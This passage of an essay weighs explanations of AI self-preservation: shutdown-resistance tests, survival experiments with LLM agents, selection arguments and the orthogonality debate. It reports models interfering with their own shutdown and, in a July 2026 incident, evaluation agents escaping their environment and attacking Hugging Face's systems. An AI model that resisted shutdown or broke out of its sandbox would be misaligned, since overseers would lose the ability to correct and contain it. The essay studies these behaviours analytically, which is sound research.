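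Other researchers have tested whether models will interfere with their own shutdown. Chin, who reviewed this work in August 2026, reports that some did, at rates that varied greatly between models. His account of the differences is not entirely reliable, since he says in one place that the Claude and Gemini models almost always complied and in another that they complied least. He also writes that nobody has confirmed such behaviour outside controlled research.

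### Three explanations

Chin's explanation, instrumental reasoning, may account for some of the shutdown tests, but it fits the Sugarscape results badly. An agent could get the treasure only by entering the poison. Dying on the way would have been no worse for the task than refusing to enter, so concern for the task can't explain staying out. The experiment with two starving agents also had no task.

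Masumori and Ikegami prefer a different explanation, that the models imitate people. Language models learn from human writing, much of which describes people trying to stay alive, so a model continuing a story about a starving creature will tend to make it fight for food. This fits the effect of the "game" sentence well, because GPT-4o attacked far less often with that sentence even though the energy and the rules were the same. They take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression in the original version came from genuine survival instincts. It seems simpler to say that the sentence gave the model a different kind of story to complete.

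The instructions may also have been unclear. Someone who says "fetch the treasure, but the poison will kill you" could be asking for a sacrifice or giving a warning, and a helpful assistant might reasonably take it as a warning. In the shutdown tests, too, a model may have to weigh an instruction to finish its work against one to let someone stop it. Chin reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it in most models, so confusion probably explains only some of the behaviour. He also passes on a suggestion that training contributes, because a model rewarded mainly for correct answers may learn to work round obstacles, including a shutdown procedure.

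Researchers could better separate these explanations by threatening an agent both before and after it finishes its task. Instrumental self-protection should end with the task, but a model imitating a frightened person may keep resisting.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that instrumental reasoning need not lead an agent to preserve itself. During an evaluation at OpenAI, hundreds of agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, the evaluation had given the agents tasks that they could not solve legitimately. The agents worked together and gathered resources that might be useful later, as Omohundro would have predicted. But some of them gave up their own environments to pass information to others. An agent has little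 instrumental reason to save itself if others can finish the job, just as the coffee robot has little reason to avoid being switched off if someone else will bring the coffee.

### Will selection reach designed agents?

Even if engineers can build agents that stop, selection might gradually replace them with agents that don't. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and some designs spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that give AI more work and fewer restrictions may do better. Hendrycks expects many rounds of this competition to favour systems that gain influence and are hard to remove, whatever their makers intended.

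Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection can be more or less Darwinian. When people choose which variants to copy with a purpose in mind, the process looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders have often made animals more docile, and AI developers can likewise select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that a competitive market might still select for something, but see no reason to assume it would be selfishness.

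Domestication has produced organisms that cannot reproduce without help. Seedless grapes are common because growers plant cuttings, and most commercial turkeys are too heavy to mate, so breeders inseminate them artificially. The selection argument leads us to expect this when someone else does the copying. A coffee robot that switches itself off could become the most common robot in the world if customers liked it, because the factory would keep making it.

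Hendrycks has a good answer, which is that people may select for persistence without meaning to. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying users within days because so many people had complained. If people are reluctant to give up systems they are fond of, systems that inspire fondness will last longer, even if those systems have no desire to persist.

The disagreement is mostly about who controls the copying. While developers decide what to copy, they can favour agents that stop. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, would be dangerous. Agents that stopped without leaving copies would then become rare, as in the soup of programs. Either way, the outcome depends on how people manage AI, not on what an agent is.

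### Is self-perpetuation the only goal that lasts?

Some writers make a stronger claim about the long run. Freestone's essay *There is only one goal or drive*, for example, treats goals other than self-perpetuation as partly an illusion. Others present the claim as an objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* and *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* both base this objection on selection.

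The most developed version is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that an extremely intelligent agent could exist whose only goal was to make paperclips. It denies that we should expect such agents to result from realistic training, self-modification and competition. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that keeps improving itself will repeatedly change how it understands the world.
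2. Each time, an agent with a goal like "make paperclips" has to work out what counts as a paperclip in its new understanding, and it has to resist changes that would make it more adaptable but alter its goal.
3. This costs effort that rivals can spend on becoming more capable.
4. So among agents that persist and compete, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake will tend to win.

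On this view, self-preservation and gathering resources start as means and become ends in themselves. The essay predicts that the winning final goal will be intelligence rather than bare survival, so its position differs slightly from Freestone's.

One objection is that a paperclip maker could do the same things as its rivals for instrumental reasons, building up its abilities now and making paperclips later. The essay replies that keeping the goal would still put it at a disadvantage. But a small disadvantage takes a long time to matter. If one kind of agent grew by 10% a year and another by 9.9%, the faster kind would need about 760 years to double its numbers relative to the slower.

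Self-perpetuation also may not avoid the difficulty in step 2. An agent that rewrites its own code, moves to new hardware and makes copies has to decide what counts as itself, which seems at least as hard as deciding what counts as a paperclip.

One of several readers who argued with the essay online pointed out that ants are very successful without being very intelligent, and suggested that large numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might defeat a few clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This is true, but it changes the measure of success from numbers to power, and only numbers matter in natural selection.

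Another objection, the strongest according to the essay, is that one agent might defeat all its rivals early and then keep whatever goal it had. The essay's reply is that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and deal with surprises, all of which intelligence helps with. That may be so, but intelligence would then be useful as a means to the agent's goal.

Other critics replied that the orthogonality thesis was only about which agents are possible, and that everyone agrees competition makes some goals more likely than others. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* had already criticized the move from this claim about possibility to a claim about what we should expect. The dispute is partly about which thesis people had in mind. Taylor quotes a strong form from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no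 difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Evidence about competition doesn't refute this either, because an agent that is easy to design can still lose to its competitors.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects the idea that all intelligent agents converge on the same goal, but she also doubts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are fully independent. Perfect rationality would take an impossible amount of computing in a complicated world, so real agents must rely on shortcuts. The orthogonality thesis would have to hold for these agents, and some goals may suit their shortcuts better than others.

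This could limit the goals a very intelligent agent can have, but it doesn't suggest that survival must be one of them. Fetching a cup of coffee is an easy goal to represent and pursue. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is explicitly about agents that persist, improve themselves and compete. A robot that fetches one cup of coffee and switches itself off needs to keep its goal for about ten minutes, which leaves little time for its idea of coffee to change or for a rival to replace the robot.
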